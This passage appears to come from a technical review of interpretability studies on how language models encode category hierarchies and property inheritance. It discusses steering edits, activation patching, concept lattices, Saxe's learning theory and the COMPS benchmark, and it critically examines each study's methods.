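The method places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, their points join into one group. In a set with two tight clusters, most of the points join early, and the two clusters join much later. Balls can also form a ring around an empty space, and the ring disappears once they grow large enough to fill the space. The method records the radius at which each group or ring appears and disappears. The distance between two records is small if slight changes to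 one would turn it into the other.

The average distance was 1.88 between two of the five domains and 4.87 between a domain and a set of points without a hierarchy. The sets without a hierarchy were random vectors and nouns sampled from film reviews, business reviews, programming questions and a general collection of English texts.

In this comparison, the vector for each of the five domains was an average over several examples and had gone through an inverted map that keeps at most a few hundred directions, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model. Either step could make the domains resemble one another and differ from the nouns, even without a hierarchy. Passing unrelated groups of nouns through the same procedure would show how much of the difference comes from the processing.

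The method also doesn't use the points' labels, so swapping the vectors for "mammal" and "panther" would leave the result unchanged. A small distance therefore doesn't show that parents and children are arranged the same way in both domains.

### Moving Tokyo to France

In a consistent hierarchy, a concept given a new parent should also take on that parent's ancestors. If Tokyo were in France, it would be in Western Europe and Europe, but if it were in China, it would still be in Eastern Asia and Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested whether models follow this logic by editing only the link from a city to its country, then asking separately about the city's country, region and continent.

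The table gives the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B. "Changed" means the new answer scored higher than the old one, and "kept" means the correct answer remained the top choice.

| Edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a country in the same region (Japan to China) | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| To another region of the same continent (Iraq to Singapore) | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
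| To another continent (Japan to France) | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

The "kept" scores are easy to achieve, since an edit that does nothing also keeps the old answers. When an edit failed to change an answer as intended, the model's top choice stayed the same in 86% of cases across all five domains.

In the last row, the continent changed for 63% of places and the country for only 30%, so for at least 33% of places the continent changed without the country changing. If the model had inferred the continent from the new country, the continent would have changed only when the country did.

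The same pattern is stronger in other domains. When the edit should have changed both a person's occupation and the broader group that includes it, the occupation changed 4% of the time and the broader group 71%, though this test included only 28 people.

A simple explanation is that the vector for "France" probably contains a component that it shares with other European countries, just as the vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal" in Park and colleagues' theory. Subtracting "Japan" and adding "France" would then push the activation directly from Asia towards Europe, with no inference from country to continent. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change passes up the hierarchy step by step.

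### Readable categories that are hard to change

Qwen3 14B, which as noted earlier encodes categories without clearly using them, had an average accuracy of 0.74, almost the same as Llama 3.1 8B, but a steering success of only 0.35. Steering was weakest for organisms, at 0.12, where averaging the activations of a category's members worked slightly better, at 0.15.

However, the result depends on the prompt format. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions, but when Sakata and colleagues used plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", averaging changed the category of organisms at a rate of 0.54. Qwen3 14B therefore does respond to changes along category directions in at least some contexts.

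Steering success also depends on the edit. In the experiment with higher ancestors, moving an organism to another category within the same broader category succeeded 82% of the time in Qwen3 14B. Moving it to a category within a different broader category succeeded only 2% of the time, although the broader category changed in 80% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B changed the organism's immediate category about 85% of the time with either kind of edit. Qwen3 14B may therefore use these directions for some decisions and not others, so its low steering score is not evidence that it doesn't use them at all.

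Training a model to follow instructions had a similar but smaller effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.71 and steering from 0.50 to 0.43 on the same test items.

### Domain and relation vary together

In their plain-sentence prompts, Sakata and colleagues use "is part of" for locations and "is a" for every other domain. "Tokyo is part of Japan" expresses a part-whole relation rather than a taxonomic one like "A dolphin is a mammal", because Tokyo is not a kind of Japan.

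The main experiments use the phrase "higher-level label (parent concept)" in the prompt for every domain, so differences in wording can't explain why maps fail to transfer. But the relation still changes with the subject in the data, because every part-whole link is about places and no link about places is taxonomic. If a map fitted to places can't steer organism concepts, the cause could be the change of subject, the change of relation, or both.

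The other four domains also mix different relations. A panther is a kind of carnivore, but Toyota is an individual company. Research topics fit the "is a" pattern poorly. Information retrieval, for example, is a branch of computer science, and a branch is arguably closer to a part than to a kind.

The results for the single shared map allow a rough check. If the relation mattered most, mixing the domains should harm locations more than the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, going from one map per domain to a single map lowered steering in every domain except research topics:

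| Domain | One map per domain | Single map |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Persons | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Organisms | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Research topics | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Steering worsened about as much for locations as for persons and organisms, so a change of subject can harm steering even when the relation stays roughly the same. This is weak evidence that the subject matters more than the relation, because each shared map came from only eight examples, of which about two on average were locations.

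A proper test would include both relations in each domain:

| | Taxonomic | Part-whole |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Tokyo, city | Tokyo, Japan |
| Organisms | robin, bird | wing, robin |

The model would be grouping the links by relation if a map fitted to "Tokyo, city" steered "robin, bird" better than it steered "Tokyo, Japan", and by subject if the reverse were true. Adding property pairs such as "Tokyo, crowded" and "robin, red" would extend the test to property relations.

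Without such a design, the study can't show whether models represent the taxonomic relation separately from the part-whole relation. The similar shapes of the five domains don't settle this either. Even if the shapes reflect real hierarchies, they may be common to hierarchies of any kind, since locations have a similar shape to the other domains.

### Where broad and narrow concepts have their effect

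Sakata and colleagues chose the layers for their maps in advance, but Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) asked in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* whether a model stores narrow concepts in earlier layers than broad ones. They took nouns for animals, foods and trees from WordNet and had the language model Grok-3 arrange them into hierarchies. They tested the resulting 241 concepts in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

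Their method replaces one noun's activation with another's. The model first reads a description that ends in "turmeric", and the researchers save the activation at that word in every layer. They then give the model the prompt "The color of a cherry is", and replace the activation at "cherry" with the one for "turmeric" in a single layer. If that layer's activation carries what the model needs to know about turmeric, the score of "yellow" should rise. The effect of layer ℓ is

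Δ(ℓ) = score of "yellow" after the replacement − score of "yellow" before it.

Almeida and colleagues took the five layers with the largest effects and averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with larger effects. They call this average the centre of gravity. A concept's centre of gravity is the average over the nouns grouped under it. A low value means the replacement works best in early layers.

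They compared each broad concept with the narrower ones directly below it. According to their summary, the narrower concept had the lower centre of gravity in about 61 to 78% of comparisons, but only 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category fall within that range. For trees, the figure was 89% in Gemma 2 9B but 22% in Llama 2 7B, where the order was mostly reversed. For animals in Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was 50%, no better than chance.

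Their statistical tests supported the predicted order in 14 or 16 of the 18 combinations, depending on the test. The evidence is probably weaker than these results suggest, because many comparisons share the same broad concept. The 45 comparisons for trees involve only six broad concepts, so one unusual concept can affect several results.

Almeida and colleagues also tested single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They changed one head at a time by replacing the noun's value vector, which holds the information that the head can pass from the noun to other tokens. The order varied widely in these tests, and narrower concepts never came first for trees in Mistral 7B. They conclude that models spread concepts over many heads, but acknowledge that changing one head may have too small an effect to measure.

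The centre of gravity probably doesn't show where a model stores a concept. Replacing a noun's activation has little effect once information from it has been copied to later tokens, as in Sakata and colleagues' failed edits to later layers. A low centre of gravity may therefore mean that this copying happens in early layers.

The test also measures only how well the activation for a concept produces a property, such as "yellow" for "turmeric", and not how well it produces a category, such as "spice". Turmeric has a typical colour but a broad concept such as "beverage" does not, so narrow and broad concepts could differ in this test because of their properties, regardless of where the model represents their place in the taxonomy.

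## Whether categories are anything more than shared properties

Almeida and colleagues compared broad and narrow categories by testing whether a model predicted a property, such as the colour of turmeric. Using a property to test categories would be harmless if a category were just a set of properties. A model that stored the properties of robins and of birds would then not need to store "a robin is a bird" as a separate fact, and it could use one code for both category and property relations.

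### The argument for a single code

The argument runs as follows:

1. A category is the set of things that have certain properties. Birds, for example, are the things that have feathers, lay eggs and so on.
2. A broader category requires fewer properties. A bird needs everything that an animal needs, plus feathers and the rest.
3. So "an x is a kind of y" is true when the properties that y requires are all among those that x requires.
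4. A model that represents each concept's properties can therefore work out the category relation by comparing them, without a separate code for "is a kind of".

Four animals and four properties are enough to try this out:

| | Moves | Flies | Hooked beak | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hawk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Eagle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trout | yes | no | no | yes |

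Grouping the animals by the properties they share gives a small taxonomy, although the table contains no category names:

| Shared properties | Animals | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | robin, hawk, eagle, trout | animal |
| Moves, flies | robin, hawk, eagle | bird |
| Moves, flies, hooked beak | hawk, eagle | bird of prey |
| Moves, gills | trout | fish |

Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical method for deriving hierarchies from such tables, defines the grouping exactly. For a set A of objects, let A′ be the properties that all of them have. For a set B of properties, let B′ be the objects that have all of them. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if A′ = B and B′ = A. The robin and the hawk don't form a concept by themselves, because the only properties they share are moving and flying, and the eagle has both of those too.

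One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's or, equivalently, if its properties are a superset. The concepts form a lattice, in which any two have a most specific concept above both (their join) and a most general concept below both (their meet). Here the join of "bird of prey" and "fish" is "animal". Their meet contains no objects, since no animal in the table has all four properties.

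The method finds groups even when a language has no word for them, such as birds that swim and hunt, an example from *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025). Xiong and Staab gave BERT sentences such as "The ... is an animal that can ...", with blanks for the animal and the ability, and filled their tables with its probabilities instead of yes or no. BERT ranked a correct match first in 75% of cases for regions and their official languages, but in only 8% for animals and their behaviours.

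One group in the resulting lattice consisted of regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Few people would call that a kind of region the way a robin is a kind of bird, but the lattice treats both groups alike. Formal Concept Analysis assumes that categories are sets of shared properties, so a successful reconstruction can't test that assumption.

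### Reading single properties layer by layer

The argument's last step requires a model to represent individual properties. Bogdan (2025) tested this in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, using 300 objects and 20 common properties from lists written by volunteers. Bogdan gave Llama 3.2 3B short texts such as "An apple" and trained a separate linear classifier for each property at each layer.

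Average accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 7 of the model's 28, then fell, and rose again slightly in the last layers. Relations between two things, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, were easiest to detect in layers 8 to 12. Bogdan didn't test the relation between a concept and its category in this way.

The volunteers listed "is a fruit" as well as "is edible", so people give categories and properties as answers to the same question. If both peaked early, the model could be using a single code for them or computing two codes in the same layers.

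Older results are similarly ambiguous. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) reports F1 scores by layer for several sets of labels. For one set of properties, the score rose from 45.7 in layer 1 to 66.3 in layer 9, and for WordNet categories it rose from 45.2 to 53.1. Both scores changed little between layers 9 and 16, so they level off at about the same depth.

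Results from early layers need some caution, because a classifier there may rely on the word itself. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify tokens very accurately in the earliest layers. Reliance on the word itself probably doesn't explain all of Bogdan's result, since accuracy was lower for the vectors entering the first layer than for those a few layers later.

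### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, combined Formal Concept Analysis with the idea that each property has a direction. An object with vector v has property m if

v·d_m ≥ τ_m,

where d_m is the property's direction and τ_m a threshold. The boundary divides the space in two, and everything on one side has the property. That side is a half-space.

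A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its properties overlap. If "bird" requires flying and "bird of prey" requires flying and hunting, the region for birds of prey lies inside the region for birds. Adding a requirement can shrink the region but never enlarge it, so one concept is a kind of another when its region lies inside the other's.

Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice, because the thresholds turn the vectors into a table of yes-or-no values and Formal Concept Analysis turns any such table into a lattice. Random directions would also produce one, so the informative part of the study is whether a real model's lattice resembles a real taxonomy.

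The tests used objects from five domains in WordNet: 7,342 animals, 7,704 plants, 2,506 foods, 1,009 events and 2,802 cognition concepts. WordNet has no suitable property labels, so OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 60 to 184 properties for each domain and labelled every object. Xiong took the objects' vectors from the last layer of three models and estimated the directions with linear discriminant analysis, the same type of method that Park and colleagues used for categories.

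To compare two concepts, Xiong gives each a profile π, which lists how far its vector extends along each property's direction. The degree to which A is a kind of B is then

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m))·σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where the sums run over the properties m, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x). The function φ gives more weight to properties that B has strongly, and σ measures how well A satisfies each one.

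Suppose the only properties are flying and hunting, and "bird" has the profile (2, −2) and "bird of prey" has (2, 2). The inclusion of "bird of prey" in "bird" is 0.88, while the inclusion of "bird" in "bird of prey" is 0.50. Unlike an ordinary similarity measure, the formula can distinguish the narrower concept from the broader one.

These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The baseline replaces the trained directions with simpler ones based on averages.

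| Domain | Has the property | Is a kind of | Is a kind of, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Foods | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Gemma 7B did about as well. Mistral 7B was somewhat worse at identifying categories, and it scored 57.1 for plants, below the baseline's 60.5. Larger Llama models improved most on events and cognition, where the properties are less concrete.

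The scores for properties are good evidence that one direction and one threshold are often enough to predict GPT-4o's labels. The scores for categories are harder to interpret because of a detail in the method. Xiong scales every profile to length 1 before comparing them. With 100 properties, a typical entry is then about 0.1 in size, and σ of such a small number is close to 0.5. All the inclusion scores fall between about 0.47 and 0.53, even the score for a concept's inclusion in itself. For small entries, the formula is approximately

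Inclusion(A ⊑ B) ≈ 0.5 + 0.25 × mean(π_A) + 0.18 × cov(π_A, π_B).

The covariance measures how well the two profiles match, and with 100 properties its term contributes at most about 0.002. The term for A alone can contribute up to 0.025. A high score may therefore mean only that A has many properties, whatever B is. A linear probe on two concatenated word vectors has much the same weakness. The formula can still rank possible categories for a single concept, because the term for A is then the same for every category.

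Xiong also looked for joins and meets. The best candidates for the join of "sparrow" and "robin" included "avian" and "songbird", as expected. For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", they included "pony", "stallion" and "mare", but nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so that meet should be empty. The printed formula for the meet also seems to be reversed. It takes the lower of the two values for each property, which keeps only the properties that both concepts have, and those define a join.

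Because categories and properties usually overlap, a direction for "lays eggs" may largely be a direction for birds and other egg-laying groups. A model that stored only categories could then pass the property test, and Xiong's method would rebuild the taxonomy from properties the model had derived from that same taxonomy.

Fixed profiles also leave out context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in prompts that mentioned, for example, a word's "conceptual category" or its "sensory and perceptual properties". They measured how each word's activation moved from its position in a neutral prompt. The movements were typically about 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, so they were partly shared and partly specific to each word. A simple way to look for separate codes for categories and properties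 would be to compare the average movements for the category and sensory prompts, although a difference might reflect only the wording.

### Why a network learns broad distinctions first

If properties come first, a network that receives only properties should form categories by itself. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how this happens in a simple case. Their network receives an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties as

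ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of connection strengths that start near zero. Training adjusts them in small steps, as in Rumelhart's network.

The following is an expanded version of their example. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The canary and salmon move, and the oak and rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns of items whose properties vary together and gives each pattern a strength s:

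| Pattern | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Oak against rose | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Here the hierarchy comes from shared properties, while *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces the hierarchical geometry of language models to how often words occur together. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

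t = (τ/s)·ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's small initial strength. With ε = 0.01, the network learns what all four items share after 2.1τ, the division into animals and plants after 3.0τ, and the individual species after 4.6τ. A network with only one matrix would learn all the patterns at nearly the same time. The theory therefore explains why Rumelhart's network, which also had several layers, separated plants from animals before it separated species.

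Partway through training, the network makes mistakes that look like reasoning from a category. When it has learned to separate animals from plants but not canaries from salmon, it predicts flying with a strength of 0.5 for both animals and 0 for both plants. The salmon's value falls to zero only when the network learns to separate the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

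The fully trained network also extends new facts to similar items. If it learns that item i has a new property, and h_i is the vector of item i in its middle layer, its prediction for item j is

h_i·h_j / ‖h_i‖².

In the example, a new property of the canary spreads to the salmon with a strength of 0.37 and to the oak with 0.14. It spreads more strongly to the salmon because of the properties the salmon shares with the canary, and no unit or connection in the network stands for "animal".

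The theory also offers an account of why "dog" seems like a category and "blue thing" doesn't. Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of a group as

C = SNR · K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f).

K_o is the number of objects in the group, and K_f is the number of properties they tend to share. N_o and N_f are the total numbers of objects and properties. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the shared properties are inside the group than outside it. The network doesn't learn a group with C ≤ 1.

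With 1,000 objects, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a group of 40 objects has a coherence of 1.26 if they share 40 properties and 0.03 if they share one. On this view, categories differ from properties only in degree, because a category is a large set of properties that occur together.

### Recovering a tree that no text describes

Saxe's network is linear and receives tidy lists of properties, so it was unclear whether the theory would apply to a transformer that learns from text. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with eight invented entities arranged in a tree with three levels of branching. Each of the seven branching points had two invented properties, and each entity inherited the properties above it. The closest entities therefore shared six properties, more distant ones four, and the most distant two.

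They expressed these facts in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in which an invented entity has an invented property. No sentence named a category or mentioned the tree. For 5,000 training steps, they mixed the sentences into the ordinary training text of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, two families whose intermediate versions are public. The invented facts made up about 2 to 4% of the text.

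One entity also had an extra property that the sentences never linked to its closest neighbour. Sobotka and colleagues measured whether the model extended the property to that neighbour with

advantage = log p(P | neighbour) − average of log p(C_i | neighbour).

P is the extra property, and the C_i are similar properties of entities outside the pair. A positive value means the model predicts that the neighbour resembles its partner more than it resembles the other entities.

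The advantage was positive in both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. Leaving out the shared properties while keeping the extra ones eliminated it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between properties and categories.

They then tried to rebuild the tree from the activations at the entities' names, using a clustering method that repeatedly paired the most similar entities or groups. The result matched the whole tree for OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it for Pythia 160M. The method failed on activations from before the models had seen the invented facts.

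The method always produces a balanced tree, so it could only go wrong in where it placed each entity. Eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. The published trees come from single training runs, but across three runs the average similarity between two entities also rose with the number of levels they shared.

Within a few hundred steps after the invented sentences stopped, the models lost both the facts and the tendency to generalise. While the models were still learning the facts, the tendency was stronger in models that had already been trained on more ordinary text.

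The advantage was smaller in larger models. Among Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest had the greatest advantage, and OLMo 2 1B did better than the 7B version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately, so they gain less from representing what entities share. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, and their advantage was smaller from the start.

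Models of every size got the same amount of data, so larger models may need more facts before they generalise. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training, which could account for some of the difference. But if the explanation is right, shared properties don't automatically lead to a shared code, because a model with enough capacity may record the properties one by one.

### Penguins and other exceptions

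The taxonomy in *Latent Taxonomies* has no exceptions, and exceptions are a problem for the argument's second premise. Suppose we add a penguin to the table of four animals. It doesn't fly and has neither a hooked beak nor gills. Its only property is that it moves, which defines "animal", so it isn't classed as a bird. A robin has all the penguin's properties and one more, so it would be classed as a kind of penguin.

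Adding a column for feathers puts the penguin among the birds, but robins still count as penguins. This is because an exception lacks a property, and in this argument a concept with fewer properties is a broader one. A column for flippers would solve this by giving penguins a property that robins don't have. But "flies" would then no longer be a property that all birds share, so the hierarchy couldn't record that birds normally fly.

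Xiong's half-spaces have the same problem. The paper's example definition of "bird" includes flying, so penguins would be outside the region.

Saxe and colleagues avoid the problem by treating category membership as a matter of degree. In their theory, an item's position on a category's axis is a weighted sum of its properties, with the weights learned in training. A penguin scores lower than a sparrow on the bird axis because it doesn't fly, but its feathers and beak can still place it clearly among the birds. This fits the finding that people are slower to confirm that unusual birds are birds.

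Weighted sums also help with categories that have no defining properties. Chess, football and patience are all games, but it is hard to find a property that all games share and nothing else has. If membership requires only enough of the typical properties, no single property has to be present in every member.

Under the weighted version, "is a kind of" is no longer strict inclusion and may not be transitive. Something can have enough of the typical properties of a y to count as a y, and y can have enough of those of a z to count as a z, while the thing has too few to count as a z. People's judgements sometimes work this way. A car seat is a kind of chair and a chair is a kind of furniture, but few people would call a car seat furniture. The weighted version may therefore describe human categories better, but it loses the simple rule from which the category relation followed.

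### What a category name adds

People can also learn a category relation without learning any properties. In experiments by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, some volunteers learned a hierarchy only as pairs of made-up category names and could still draw inferences from it. Language models also read sentences that state only a category, such as "A dax is a bird", which doesn't mention feathers or wings, though a reader can infer them.

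Sobotka and colleagues reply in advance that "is an animal" is formally just another property, shared by all the entities below a branching point. Their method could include such labels without change. But if belonging to a category counts as a property, the claim that categories are sets of shared properties is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. The claim can be tested only if the properties are ones, like wings and feathers, that can be described without naming the category.

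A category name may also support more inferences than an ordinary property. We can infer much more about a dax's other properties from learning that it is a bird than from learning that it is blue. Saxe's theory could explain this difference, since "is a bird" occurs together with many other properties and "is blue" with few. The name would then be a very informative property, and a model wouldn't need to represent it differently from other properties.

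Even then, the model would have to compute the two relations differently. In Xiong's scheme, checking whether robins are red takes one inner product and one threshold, while checking whether robins are birds means comparing the profiles of "robin" and "bird" across all the properties. The relations would therefore be separable in one sense, because each would have its own map even though the concepts share a code.

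The experiment with invented entities shows that shared properties are one source of category structure in a model's activations. It doesn't rule out a separate representation of "is a", because the models were never given an invented category name. The same method could test for such a representation by giving some groups of entities an extra shared property and others a sentence such as "bisder is a florp", repeated equally often. If the category sentence drew the entities closer together than the extra property did, or caused new facts to spread further among them, its effect would go beyond that of an ordinary shared property.

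## How models pass properties from a category to its members

Property inheritance tests how a model uses category and property relations together. To conclude that corgis are daxable because dogs are, a model has to combine the stated property relation, that dogs are daxable, with the unstated category relation, that corgis are dogs.

A model could also reach the answer without a category link. Corgis resemble dogs, so a model that extends properties to similar things would usually be right. New properties may have spread this way among the invented entities in Sobotka and colleagues' study, where no sentence named a category.

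People seem to rely partly on similarity too. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 1998 experiments in which the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds. Sloman suggested that people may compute similarity instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

Members that don't much resemble their category, and non-members that do, can show whether a model extends a property based on category membership or similarity. By one measure that Rodriguez and colleagues used, a spear is more similar to garden tools than a hose is. When told that garden tools are "daxable", a made-up property, a model should extend it more readily to the hose if it relies on membership, and to the spear if it relies on similarity.

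### COMPS and its distractors

The 2022 test set COMPS, by Misra and colleagues, used real properties and invented members. A typical pair was "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same text with "penguin" instead of "robin". A model passed if it gave "can fly" a higher probability in the robin version. Because "wug" is an invented word, the model had to get the property from the stated category.

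Misra and colleagues then added a distractor: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The model now had to prefer "a wug can fly" to "a dax can fly". The table shows the average accuracy of 22 models on questions about animals, where guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Property stated directly ("A robin can fly") | 67.1% |
| One invented animal | 68.9% |
| Distractor before the relevant sentence | 59.2% |
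| Distractor after the relevant sentence | 47.2% |

The second score looks like successful inheritance, but a model could get it just by associating "robin" with "fly". Models also passed 41.3% of these tests when they got the underlying fact wrong. The distractor makes simple association useless, because both animals appear with either ending.

In models that read from left to right, a distractor lowered accuracy most when it came just before the conclusion, and larger models did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fell to about 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, even on facts it had got right when they were stated directly. It mostly gave the property to the invented animal mentioned last, so the failure has more to do with tracking which word goes with which animal than with taxonomy.

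Later models did better when given solved examples. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave 12 models up to six examples, with and without instructions. Many then did about as well on the distractor test as their knowledge of the facts allowed. But when the question was changed to "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several models picked an animal by its position in the text. The four models trained to follow instructions stayed above chance on both versions, although one still favoured the animal mentioned first.

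Researchers still use COMPS to test small models. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) used image data to set some of the starting word vectors. This raised scores by 3.65 points on the test with one invented animal, but had almost no effect when there was a distractor.

### Familiar nouns and an invented property

Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the COMPS design by using familiar nouns and an invented property, so that similarity between the nouns could affect the answer. They tested four models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their questions covered 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 of a category and a non-member. For each category, half of the non-members were the most similar available and half were the least similar.

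One of the two similarity measures compares word-sense vectors that a language model learned from text. The other uses people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship. On the second measure, a bee is closer to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

These are answers from Gemma 2 9B to questions about whether something is daxable, given that garden tools are:

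| Object | Garden tool? | Similarity to garden tools | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Neither membership nor similarity alone explains all four answers. If only membership mattered, the hose would score as high as the shovel, and the spear would score as low as the ham. If only similarity mattered, the spear would score higher than the hose.

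On average, the models favoured "yes" for members and "no" for non-members, except that Llama 3 8B also favoured "yes" for non-members that were similar on the odd-one-out measure. The models were generally more likely to answer "yes" when the nouns were similar. Overall, their answers matched category membership in 79 to 90% of cases. When the premise and the question named different properties, the models correctly favoured "no" in 83 to 98% of cases, so they weren't only comparing the nouns.

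Rodriguez and colleagues report that similarity explains many of the errors. The probability of "yes" had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with the odd-one-out similarity measure and 0.26 to 0.42 with the word-sense measure. However, the choice of non-members produces some correlation by itself, because a quarter of the pairs are non-members picked for being dissimilar. If members and the similar non-members are about equally close to their category, a model that used only membership would still show a correlation of about 0.4. The word-sense correlations are therefore weak evidence that similarity affects the model's answers. The odd-one-out correlations and the differences among members, such as the one between the shovel and the hose, are stronger evidence.

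### Searching for the subspace

To find where the models make this inference, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes a step in the model's reasoning. Here, the model works out whether B is a kind of A and uses the result to answer.
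2. The model reads a "base" question about an unrelated pair, such as birds and orchids, and a "source" question about a related pair, such as birds and robins.
3. The researcher takes the activation from the same layer and token position in both questions and multiplies each by a rotation matrix R. This describes the activations along new axes without changing any lengths or angles.
4. The researcher replaces some of the base activation's new coordinates with those from the source, rotates the result back and checks whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes".
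5. A training procedure adjusts R to make the predicted answers more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests R on new questions.

In symbols, the new activation is

h* = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R·h_base + m ∘ R·h_source],

where m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep, and ∘ multiplies two lists component by component. Rodriguez and colleagues used a version by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

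The rotation matters because a model may spread one piece of information over many components. Suppose an activation has two components (x, y), and the category link depends on their sum, while their difference encodes something else. The base is (0, −2) and the source is (3, −1), so the sums are −2 and 2. Swapping either x or y alone would change both the sum and the difference. After a 45-degree rotation, the sum and the difference lie on separate axes (apart from a constant factor). Swapping only the sum then gives (2, 0) in the original coordinates, which has the source's sum of 2 and the base's difference of 2.

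### What the subspace carries

Swaps at the category noun worked poorly, as expected, because a model that has processed only "dogs" can't yet have related it to "corgis". Swaps worked well at the end of the member noun (around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B) and at the end of the prompt.

The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that category membership predicts. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the search on a mixture of pairs, then tested it on a similar mixture and on a set of only conflicting cases (dissimilar members and similar non-members). The table shows the best score for each model.

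| Model | Word-sense, mixed | Word-sense, conflicting | Odd-one-out, mixed | Odd-one-out, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The subspace carries information about both membership and similarity. The scores fall on conflicting cases, which shouldn't happen if it carried only membership. But they don't fall well below 0.5, as they would if it carried only similarity, because the swaps would then give the wrong answer in most of those cases. The drop is small for the word-sense measure and large for the odd-one-out measure, which also correlated more strongly with the models' answers.

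A flexible search could find a subspace that works by accident. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the search to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower. Restricting the search to rotations also makes accidental success less likely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports scores above 80% in models with random weights when the search can use non-linear maps.

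The controls don't establish that the subspace represents the relation "is a kind of". Geiger and colleagues found an apparent representation of this relation in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Swapping it gave the predicted answer every time. But a second search inside the subspace found a smaller part that encoded the identity of one of the words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't run this second search, so their subspace could also hold two nouns that later layers compare.

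The subspace could also hold something close to the final answer. On the mixed pairs, the swaps produced the predicted answer about as often as the models gave the right answer without a swap. One could check this by swapping in the subspace from a related pair when the premise and the question name different properties. If the subspace carries only the category link, the answer should stay "no".

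### Reversing the inference

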